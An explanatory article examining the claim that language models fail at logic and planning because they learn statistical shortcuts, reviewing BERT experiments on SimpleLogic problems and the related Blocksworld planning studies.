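# Statistical surface features as an explanation of language models' failures at reasoning and planning

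## What the claim says and where it came from

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text. Until about 2023, they often failed at small logic and planning problems that most people can solve, even while they wrote fluent essays and working code. One explanation is that the models respond to statistical regularities in the problems instead of working through the facts and rules that determine the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this explanation in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using small problems in propositional logic, where every statement is either true or false. Researchers at Arizona State University then applied it to planning.

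The explanation has four parts, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the rest.

1. Reasoning problems carry statistical features. A statistical feature is a quantity that one can compute from a problem without solving it, such as its number of rules, and that correlates with the right answer without determining it.
2. Models trained on reasoning problems use these features to produce their answers.
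3. This use causes failures, because the correlations change when the problems come from a different source.
4. The failures of language models at planning are a case of the same thing.

A set of problems could contain a feature that a trained model ignores. A model could also rely slightly on the number of rules but fail mostly for another reason, such as a problem needing more steps than the model can carry out. The first three parts could be right about a small model trained on logic problems but wrong about a large general-purpose model asked for a plan. Zhang and colleagues argued for those three parts, while the fourth depends on work by other people.

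### A feature and a structure in one puzzle

Here is a puzzle of the kind that Zhang and colleagues used. Alice is kind, and Alice is tall. There are three rules:

- If Alice is kind and tall, she is brave.
- If Alice is brave, she is calm.
- If Alice is eager, she is proud.

The statement "Alice is calm" is true. The two facts together satisfy the first rule, so Alice is brave, and so by the second rule she is calm. Reaching this answer takes two successive inferences, so the puzzle has a reasoning depth of two.

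If one word is changed so that the first rule reads "if Alice is kind and eager, she is brave", the answer becomes false. Nothing in the puzzle establishes that Alice is eager, so the first rule never applies, and the second can't apply without it. In these puzzles, anything that can't be proved counts as false. Both versions have two facts and three rules, and their rules have the same number of conditions. Any method that looks only at those counts must therefore give both versions the same answer and get one wrong. The versions differ in their underlying structure, which consists of the facts, the rules and the way they depend on one another. That structure determines the answer, whatever the wording or source of the puzzle.

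A model can still do better than chance over many puzzles by counting the rules alone. In one large collection that Zhang and colleagues generated, the answer was true for most problems with more than 40 rules. The researchers do not treat statistical learning as a fault in general. A model that judges whether a film review is favourable ought to learn that the word "happy" goes with favourable reviews, because the task consists mostly of such associations. Associations may also exist in logic problems, but a correct method does not use them.

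### How models learn, and what a shortcut is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did follow more probable. This procedure favours anything in the text that improves prediction, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason. BERT, the Google model that Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments, learned from text by filling in hidden words instead. The researchers then trained it further to label logic problems true or false.

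The way training problems are generated determines the training distribution, which is how often each kind of problem occurs, such as problems with a long list of rules or problems whose answer is true. Problems generated in another way are out of distribution. The laws of logic are the same for both sets of problems, so a model that has learned to apply them should do about equally well on both. A model will do worse on the new ones if it has learned a shortcut, a way of reaching answers from statistical features that works on familiar data and fails when the correlations change. Much of the evidence on the question therefore comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one distribution and test it on another.

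A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In planning, for example, researchers have asked models to write out, for every action, the state before it, why the action is possible, and the state that results. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. BERT wrote no chain of thought, and reasoning models arrived only after Zhang and colleagues had made their argument.

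### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. The task is to find a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). Carrying out *a* in state *s* removes the facts in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*), so the new state is (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is valid if the preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs can read directly.

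Blocksworld is among the best-known planning domains. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and it can pick up or unstack a block only if it is empty and the block is clear, meaning that no other block sits on top. Suppose there are three blocks. Blue sits on orange, while orange and red sit on the table. The goal is a single tower with orange on red and red on blue. This plan is valid:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
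|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange, blue is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds blue; orange becomes clear |
| 2 | Put down blue | The hand holds blue | Blue is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up red | Red is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds red |
| 4 | Stack red on blue | The hand holds red, blue is clear | Red is on blue and clear; blue is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
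| 5 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 6 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, red is clear | Orange is on red; red is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

Moving steps 5 and 6 ahead of steps 3 and 4 makes the plan fail. Orange goes onto red, which achieves half of the goal, but the next action is to pick up red, which is impossible with orange on top of it. The failed plan contains the same six actions as the valid one, so the counts again match and only the dependencies between the steps distinguish the two plans.

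But plans differ from the logic problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiments in a way that matters for the fourth part of the claim. Each logic problem has one of two answers, so it is easy to say what it means for the number of rules to correlate with "true". A plan is a whole sequence of actions, often one of several valid ones, so anyone who says that a model plans from statistical features has to say which features, and which part of the plan they predict.

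### From language inference to logic

Researchers suspected that language models reach right answers by unsound methods before the work on logic began. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) described three rules of thumb that often give the correct answer in this task but are not valid. One is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Another is to answer yes when the second sentence appears in the first as an unbroken run of words, and the last is to answer yes when it appears there as a complete grammatical unit.

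McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from cases where these rules of thumb fail, and tried four models on it, including BERT. The models behaved as if they had adopted the rules. BERT did well on the test questions from MNLI, a standard training set for the task, but poorly on HANS. *SesameBERT* (2019), a paper on a modified version of BERT, suggests this is because MNLI probably contains too few counterexamples to stop a model from learning the word-overlap rule. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treated shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

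Models seemed to do better at formal reasoning. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on computer-generated facts and rules written as English sentences. The models reached 99% accuracy, and still scored above 95% on problems that needed substantially longer chains of inference than those in training. They also handled two hand-written sets of rules, as well as paraphrased rules. Clark and colleagues interpreted these results fairly cautiously, writing that the models learned to "reason (or emulate reasoning)" and calling them limited "soft theorem provers".

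Zhang and colleagues replied to this line of work two years later. Like Clark and colleagues, they trained on randomly sampled problems and got near-perfect scores, but accuracy fell sharply when they sampled the test problems by a different method. The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Clark and colleagues had mainly varied the length of the inference and the wording, and only their two hand-written sets varied where the rules came from. Zhang and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied how the facts and rules were combined.

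Their explanation also went further than the earlier work on shortcuts. Researchers usually attribute shortcuts in a language dataset to the people who collected or labelled the examples, whose habits leave traces that a model can exploit. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by generating their problems with a program, using one fixed sentence template and adjectives that had no meaning for the task. They concluded that statistical features are inherent in reasoning problems and that a more careful dataset would not remove them. They added, citing McCoy and colleagues, that the variety and background knowledge in ordinary language might well make such features stronger.

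### From logic to planning

The planning researchers started out independently of the work on logic. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) presented a set of Blocksworld tests on which OpenAI's GPT-3 did very badly. The first version appeared in June 2022, a month after Zhang and colleagues' preprint, and does not cite it. It gives a simpler explanation for the failures, that language models "only provide the most likely text completion for a given prompt", with no guarantee that the completion is sound reasoning. In a revised version, which covers more models, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that they did not expect fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of one task) to help much. They cited Zhang and colleagues for the view that language models "tend to focus on correlational features even with extensive training". This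 first link between the two literatures was a prediction, as the group had not yet reported a fine-tuning experiment.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their plans, solved 82 of 500 new ones. They called the result unsurprising and again cited Zhang and colleagues. A later 2023 version of the paper, subtitled *A Critical Investigation*, gave the figure as 122 of 600 and linked the result most plainly to Zhang and colleagues' argument. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that the result agreed with the argument that models trained for reasoning concentrate on "the inherent statistical features instead of the causal structure". The phrase "causal structure" is their own gloss, where Zhang and colleagues had written of a "correct reasoning function".

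This is weak evidence for the fourth part of the claim. One would expect a low score after fine-tuning if GPT-3 had learned a shortcut, but also if 1,000 problems were too few to learn from. Valmeekam and colleagues did not identify a feature that the fine-tuned model was using.

They also made a looser claim of pattern matching, based on other evidence. Each test prompt contained an example problem with its plan. When they took problems that an instruction-following version of GPT-3 had solved and swapped the example for a different one, accuracy dropped a great deal. They inferred that the model was mostly matching patterns and had not built an internal model of the domain from the prompt. They drew a similar conclusion from tests that disguised the names of the actions. Pattern matching in this sense is related to the use of statistical features but broader. It includes copying from an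 example in the prompt or relying on the everyday meaning of a word like "stack", and neither requires any quantity that correlates with right answers across a training set.

Zhang and colleagues ran no planning experiment, and the conclusion of their 2022 preprint does not mention planning. The closing sentence of the conference version, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, suggests that training on datasets might not be enough for a model to learn complex behaviours "such as reasoning and planning". That version appeared in August 2023, six months after the Arizona State group first used the logic results to explain a planning score.

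## Why reasoning problems carry statistical features

Zhang and colleagues made their case on a set of computer-generated logic problems that they called SimpleLogic.

### SimpleLogic

Like the puzzle about Alice, each problem consists of facts, rules and a query, which is the statement to judge true or false. Simple statements such as "Alice is kind" are called atoms. A rule has the form A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, where ∧ means "and". If all the conditions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the conclusion B holds too. Logicians call a rule of this form a definite clause. Because these rules contain no "or" or "not", an ordinary program can easily solve the problems by forward chaining. The program starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions it has established, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new follows. The answer is true if the query is among the results.

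SimpleLogic contains the problems that fall within these limits:

- 5 to 30 atoms, taken from a list of 150 adjectives
- at most four times as many rules as atoms, so never more than 120, with one to three conditions each
- at least one fact, and no more facts than atoms
- a reasoning depth from 0 to 6

For a true query, the reasoning depth is the depth of the shallowest proof. A false query has no proof, so its depth is how far one must work backwards from the query before every possible proof has failed.

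### Two ways to sample the problems

Giving every possible problem the same chance of being included in a dataset works badly because large problems vastly outnumber small ones. With 30 atoms there are 122,670 possible rules, so each further rule on the list multiplies the number of possible problems by more than 100,000. Zhang and colleagues calculated that over 99.99% of a uniform sample would have 30 atoms and 120 rules, so they used two other methods.

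In Rule-Priority (RP) sampling, a program first chooses how many atoms, rules and facts to use, drawing each number uniformly from its range. It then fills the rules with random atoms, picks the facts and the query at random, and computes the answer by forward chaining.

Label-Priority (LP) sampling starts from the answers. The program arranges the atoms in layers and makes each one true or false with equal probability. Every atom above the first layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same truth value as the conclusion. The program then adds random rules until it reaches a randomly drawn total, rejecting any that would derive a false atom from true ones. The true atoms of the first layer become the facts.

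Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, though with different frequencies. The researchers released a dataset of 840,000 problems, according to *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), a study that added proof steps to it. A third are RP problems, a third are LP problems, and the rest are RP problems balanced for the number of rules.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Logical entailment is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of facts and rules still follows when more are added. Suppose a program draws the rules at random while the atoms, facts and query stay fixed. It can produce a random set of *n* + 1 rules by drawing *n* and then adding one. The extra rule may make an unprovable query provable, but it can never do the reverse. So the probability of a true answer can't fall as the number of rules grows, and it will usually rise.

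Suppose there are three atoms, where A is the only fact and C is the query, and each rule has one condition. There are six possible rules: A → B, A → C, B → A, B → C, C → A and C → B. C is provable from a set of rules if the set contains A → C, or both A → B and B → C. Of the 15 possible pairs of rules, five contain A → C and one consists of A → B and B → C, so C is provable from six pairs.

| Number of rules | Possible sets | Sets that prove C | Probability that C is true |
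|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 6/15 (40%) |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 13/20 (65%) |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 13/15 (87%) |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 (100%) |

Someone who answers "true" whenever there are three or more rules, and "false" otherwise, does no inference. If the five set sizes are equally common, they would be right 79% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "true". The RP problems show the same pattern with larger sets of rules. Zhang and colleagues found that the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

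### The branching factor and joint features

Other features are less obvious. A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being provable, the first would apply one time in eight and the second one time in two. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the branching factor of a problem, which is the average length of its facts and rules:

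branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

Each fact counts as one atom. A rule's length must include its conclusion, although the paper doesn't state this. One of its examples has 15 facts, 58 rules and a branching factor of at least 2.65, whereas counting only the conditions would give at most 2.59. The puzzle about Alice in the previous section has two facts and three rules, of lengths 3, 2 and 2, so its branching factor is (2 + 7) / (2 + 3) = 1.8. In the RP data, true answers become rarer as the branching factor rises.

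A joint feature combines several such quantities and can predict the answer much better than any of them alone. Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have a true answer. The share rises to 97.5% if the branching factor is also between 2.65 and 2.75, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. A fairly high branching factor makes a true answer more likely here because 15 facts pull the average down towards one, so a value near 2.7 usually requires many rules, and many rules favour a true answer. What one feature predicts therefore depends on the others, and the researchers argue that nobody could list all the useful combinations.

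### What it costs to balance a feature

One can remove a feature from a dataset by discarding problems until it no longer predicts the answer. Take *N* problems that share a feature value, such as having 80 rules, and let *p* be the share with the more common answer. Only (1 − *p*)*N* problems have the other answer. Keeping all of those and an equal number of the rest leaves 2(1 − *p*)*N*. To end up with *N* problems again, one must start with a sample that is larger by the factor

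*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) = 0.5 / (1 − *p*).

The published counts for 80 rules fit this. Of 2,322 problems, 92.7% had a true answer, and 339 were left after balancing, a reduction by a factor of 6.8. The joint features cost far more:

| Feature values in RP | Share of true answers | Required factor *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | about 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20 |
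| 15 facts, the same branching factor, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The most unbalanced value determines how many problems must be sampled for the whole dataset, because Zhang and colleagues also wanted to keep the original mix of small and large problems. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 took 5.6 million sampled problems and 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They estimated that balancing up to 110 rules would take ten times as much, and stopped at 80, which covered 90% of the data.

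They concluded that removing many features together is computationally infeasible. This holds for the method of discarding problems, but the formula also gives reason to doubt the goal itself. The most complete joint feature is a full description of the facts and rules, which determines the answer, so *p* = 1 and the required sample is infinite. Balancing it would also leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) made this point about language data in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, using the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the value, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding every pair again with the wrong value.

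### A network that could solve every problem

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT model with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of depth up to *n* − 2 if someone sets its internal numbers, or weights, by hand. So if BERT falls back on statistical features in these problems, the reason is not that it is too small to do anything else.

The construction implements forward chaining inside the network. The first layer turns each rule into a block of numbers with room for three conditions and a conclusion. It fills unused condition slots with a dummy condition that is always true, and it stores a fact as a rule that always applies. Each atom has a list of numbers that identifies it, called its signature, and another number that records whether the network has proved it.

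Each later layer then makes one round of inferences in two stages. First, the attention mechanism, which lets one part of the text draw information from another, matches every condition with conclusions that have the same signature and copies their truth value. A proved condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one gets a value between 0 and 0.2. The layer then adds up the values of a rule's three conditions. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three are proved and at most 2.2 if any is not, so the network marks the conclusion as proved when the sum exceeds a threshold between these numbers.

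The researchers also built this network in the standard BERT format, and it solved problems of depth up to 10 with 100% accuracy. SimpleLogic's problems only go up to depth 6. If a trained BERT of the same size fails on them, it has the capacity to solve them, but training did not find the right weights. The proof does not show that training could easily find them. The hand-made weights include a constant of about 700 to keep the attention sharply focused, and ordinary training may never come near such a solution.

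The proof also doesn't extend to problems of arbitrary size. Vompa and Tammet note in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every definite-clause problem in a single pass. On very deep problems, a model that writes no intermediate steps may therefore fail for a reason unrelated to statistical features.

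### Why training may favour simple features

Even if good weights exist, training may settle on others. The usual proposed explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Shah and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with images made of two halves, one showing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. But the 2026 paper also used a method that picks out a network's most important components, and found that networks do generally learn something about the vehicle.

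Networks also learn differences in averages before more complicated statistics, and language models learn early which word tends to follow which, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more study of the training process. It adds that networks may favor frequent patterns rather than simple ones, though in natural data frequent patterns are often simple.

Transformers seem to favour functions of low sensitivity, meaning that changing one part of the input rarely changes the output. Provability is often more sensitive. In the puzzle about Alice, changing one word reversed the answer but left the number of rules the same. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a bias of this kind for untrained transformers with random weights. But the theory also predicts that a function called FIRST should be practically unlearnable,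 and in the paper's experiments transformers learned it at ordinary input lengths.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more quantitative account. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A solution costs *L* bits to describe, plus *D* bits for each example that it predicts imperfectly, so its total cost over *N* examples is *L* + *N* × *D*. A shortcut has a small *L* and a large *D*, and the correct method the opposite. The correct method becomes cheaper once

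*N* > (*L*_correct − *L*_shortcut) / (*D*_shortcut − *D*_correct).

If the correct method takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch to it comes at 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where the colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the answer. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

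This account suggests that a model trained on hundreds of thousands of SimpleLogic problems would stop relying on the number of rules alone, which is a poor predictor. The model would keep using a shortcut only if it were nearly as accurate as real inference on the training distribution. A complicated joint feature might be that accurate.

Researchers do not agree on where simplicity bias comes from, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent. Many explanations start from gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. But methods that use no gradients also favor simple solutions, perhaps because these solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights, an idea that *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes. The bias also depends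 on engineers' choices. In simplified linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one after another, whereas a variant called spectral descent learns them all at the same speed, as *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains. The bias is well documented, but mostly on images and small artificial functions. It makes shortcuts in logic problems plausible but does not prove that any particular model uses one.

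### What makes a feature a shortcut

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a strict standard for language tasks, that no single feature should make one answer more likely than another. They blamed violations mainly on the people who collect data. Suppose a word occurs equally often with the answers "yes" and "no", and the collectors discard a share *r* of its "no" examples. The share of its remaining examples with the answer "yes" is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if *r* is one half, however much data they collect. SimpleLogic fails the same standard even though a program generated it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects that such correlations do not all have the same status, and that "spurious" has traditionally described those without a direct causal explanation. By that definition, the number of rules is a borderline case, because adding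 a rule can make a query provable.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give a formal definition that depends on the model. They call a feature "core" if two problems share its value exactly when they share the right answer. For SimpleLogic, provability is such a feature. To compare two features α and β, they take all pairs of problems that differ in α but agree in β. Over these pairs they compute

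*S*_α = (share to which the model gives equal answers) − (share whose right answers are equal),

and they define *S*_β the other way round. If *S*_α is strongly negative, the model separates problems that belong together, as it would if it were following α. The feature α is a shortcut relative to β if *S*_α < *S*_β.

Li and colleagues prove that a core feature is never a shortcut, and that every model which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut. The second theorem is weaker than it seems, because a model's own output usually qualifies as a feature, and it meets the definition of a shortcut whenever the model makes mistakes. So the theorem can't be used to tell whether a model counts rules. To find that out, researchers have to name a specific feature and show that the model's answers follow it on problems where it predicts the wrong answer.

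### How inherent the features are

Zhang and colleagues call statistical features "inherent" to logical reasoning. Their example is that true answers become more common as the number of rules grows. They write that their argument for this pattern "assumes nothing about data distributions", and that the pattern should appear in any dataset that wasn't built adversarially. They found it under RP, LP and uniform sampling, with a somewhat different curve in each.

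The argument assumes that the sampling method adds rules without regard to the answer. Uniform sampling meets this condition, and so does RP as long as the number of atoms stays fixed. Monotonicity still holds under LP, but LP fails the condition because it rejects exactly those additional rules that would make a false query provable. LP chooses the query's answer by a coin flip and draws the number of rules separately, so at that stage the number should carry practically no information about the answer.

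The correlation in the LP data must then have another source, probably the selection by depth. The researchers collected equal numbers of problems at each reasoning depth, which can favour large problems for one answer and small ones for the other. Vompa and Tammet found a similar effect in RP data. False problems whose depth was measured backwards from the query were mostly shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a problem's complexity became a clue to its answer.

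Vompa and Tammet also generated their own RP and LP problems, balancing depth differently, and measured how strongly various features correlate with the answer being true. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | 0.437 |
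| Times the query occurs in the problem | 0.431 | −0.068 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | 0.102 |

The number of rules correlates positively with true answers in both sets. The correlations for three other features change sign between the sets, including the one for the number of facts, which Zhang and colleagues had expected to behave like the number of rules. The branching factor has a weak positive correlation where Zhang and colleagues had found a negative one, though Vompa and Tammet may have computed it differently. "Inherent" is therefore too strong a word for any particular correlation. It fits the more modest claim that ordinary ways of generating logic problems nearly always leave some simple quantity correlated with the answer, and that the sampling method determines which quantity and in which direction. Deliberate balancing can also weaken the correlations. When Vompa and Tammet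 added a near-copy of each problem with the opposite answer, the correlation for the number of rules in RP fell from 0.277 to 0.019.

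## Training experiments on logic problems

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of BERT on RP problems and another on LP problems, then tested each copy on new problems of both kinds. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers. The hand-made network can solve every problem in the set with that many layers.

Each dataset had equal numbers of problems at every reasoning depth from 0 to 6. The 2022 preprint gives 80,000 problems per depth, or 560,000 in all, and the conference version gives 40,000 and 280,000, but both report the same accuracies. The smaller total is consistent with the released dataset, which has three parts of 280,000 problems each. Training took 20 passes through the data and less than two days on four graphics cards.

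### Results within and across the two samples

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each reasoning depth. Each column heading names the training problems first and the test problems second.

| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
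| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Both copies did very well on new problems from their own training distribution and much worse on problems from the other. At depth 6, the RP-trained copy scored 95.5% on RP and 57.3% on LP. The LP-trained copy scored 99.9% on LP at depth 2 but 53.0% on RP.

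Averaged over all depths, the RP-trained copy scored 88.2% on LP, and the LP-trained copy scored 66.5% on RP. The RP-trained copy's accuracy fell gradually as depth increased, and it still solved nine in ten LP problems at depth 4. The LP-trained copy failed on a third of the RP problems even at depth 1, where the answer takes a single inference.

Zhang and colleagues trained a third copy of the model on a mixture of RP and LP, to test whether the two complement each other and a model needs to see both. The instructions in the experiments' code repository, joshuacnf's *paradox-learning2reason*, call for half of each dataset, which keeps the total size the same. This copy scored 95.6% on the mixture at depth 6. At the same depth, it scored 55.2% on LP*, which the researchers made by slightly altering the LP method so that queries would tend to have more alternative proofs. They wrote that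 they had found no evidence that enriching the training distribution further would produce a model that reasons. But they had tried only one mixture and had not increased the amount of data.

These comparisons show that the models fail out of distribution, but not why. The RP-trained copy may have relied on statistical features that predict the answer differently in LP. It may also have learned a way of chaining rules that works on the arrangements common in RP but fails on the layered ones that LP produces.

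### What guessing would score

Flipping a coin gives 50% on average. Always giving the same answer can do better at a particular depth, because the researchers balanced the number of problems at each depth but not the answers within it. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson repeated the BERT experiments on the released data in *Reasoning in Transformers*, and their appendix makes it possible to work out the share of false answers in RP:

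| Reasoning depth | RP problems with the answer "false" (%) | Accuracy of LP-trained BERT on RP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 35 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 46 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 76 | 69.2 |

The LP-trained copy's accuracy on RP problems rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, probably because it answered "false" to most of the deeper problems and more of those answers happened to be right. Always answering "false" would score 76% at depth 6. Enström and colleagues saw the same tendency to answer "false" in another LP-trained model, which correctly answered only 3% of the true RP queries at depth 6.

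Across all of LP, 49% of the answers are true. The paper has no breakdown of LP by depth, so it is unclear exactly how the RP-trained copy's 57.3% compares with always giving the more common answer, but that score is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The repeated experiments showed the same overall pattern, but some figures differed a great deal. RP-trained BERT scored 50.0% on LP at depth 6, against 57.3% in the original. LP-trained BERT scored 92.5% on RP at depth 1, against 66.9%. Enström and colleagues used the same settings and random seeds, and they attribute the differences to factors such as hardware. Both LP-trained models scored at least 99.8% on LP at depth 1 but differed by about 26 percentage points on RP at the same depth, so accuracy on the training distribution is a poor guide to the method a model has learned.

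### Removing one feature

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the number of rules by training another copy on balanced RP, the resampled problems in which this number, up to 80, no longer predicts the answer. The table compares its accuracy on the deeper problems with that of the copy trained on RP.

| Trained on | Tested on | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
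| RP | Balanced RP | 97.5 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| RP | LP | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | RP | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Balanced RP | Balanced RP | 98.7 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Balanced RP | LP | 97.6 | 93.1 | 81.3 | 68.1 |

At depth 6, the RP-trained copy scored 95.5% on ordinary RP but 88.3% on balanced RP. This drop is the evidence for the second part of the claim, that trained models use statistical features to produce their answers. The preprint states that the drop "can only be explained" by use of the number of rules, which the conference version softens to "is explained".

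The softer wording is still a little too strong, because balanced RP seems to be harder in general. At depth 6, the copy trained on balanced RP also scored 2.6 points lower on it than on ordinary RP. Balancing discards many true problems with long lists of rules and so leaves a larger share of false ones. To recognise a false problem, a solver has to rule out every route to the query, and a long list may contain many routes. If 2.6 of the 7.2 points come from this extra difficulty, reliance on the number of rules accounts for about 4.6. The same subtraction on Enström and colleagues' figures gives 4.0. The effect appears in both experiments, but it is modest. At depths 0 to 4, the original copy lost less than two points on balanced RP.

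Training on balanced RP also raised accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. This supports the third part of the claim, that using these features causes failures when the correlations change. It is better evidence of causation than the drop in accuracy from RP to LP, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the model failed less often. Enström and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

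A more direct test would check whether the model's errors depend on the number of rules, using false problems with many rules and true problems with few. Both papers break down BERT's accuracy only by reasoning depth.

### How much the number of rules explains

At depth 6, the RP-trained copy was 42.7 points short of a perfect score on LP, and balancing recovered 10.8 of them, or about a quarter. The same calculation for other depths, and for the repeated experiments, gives similar or smaller shares:

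| Depth | Points missing on LP, original | Recovered by balancing | Points missing on LP, repeated | Recovered by balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.6 | 2.7 (28%) | 16.2 | 3.8 (23%) |
| 5 | 25.0 | 6.3 (25%) | 34.4 | 7.0 (20%) |
| 6 | 42.7 | 10.8 (25%) | 50.0 | 7.2 (14%) |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features, which they say can be arbitrarily complex. They did not balance a second feature to see whether accuracy would rise again. Without such a test, this part of their explanation is hard to refute, because the model could always be using a feature nobody has thought of.

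Even the estimate for the number of rules is uncertain. It may be too low, because the correlation remained above 80 rules and because the number of rules can still predict the answer in combination with other features. It may also be too high, because discarding problems changes the dataset in other ways, such as how many facts the remaining problems with many rules have, and part of the gain may come from those changes.

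It is also unclear why relying on the number of rules should hurt on LP at all, since a model that leaned towards "true" when there were many rules would be leaning the right way in both sets. Zhang and colleagues point to the somewhat different shapes of the two curves. Alternatively, BERT may have combined the number of rules with features such as the number of facts, whose correlation with the answer changes direction in Vompa and Tammet's data.

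### No reasoning, or partial reasoning

Zhang and colleagues argue that because the correct reasoning function is the same for every sample, a model that fails on a new sample "has not learned to reason". This follows if learning to reason means solving every problem in SimpleLogic. But by that standard, the model's 95.5% accuracy on RP at depth 6 would already show that it had not learned to reason, and testing it on LP would have been unnecessary.

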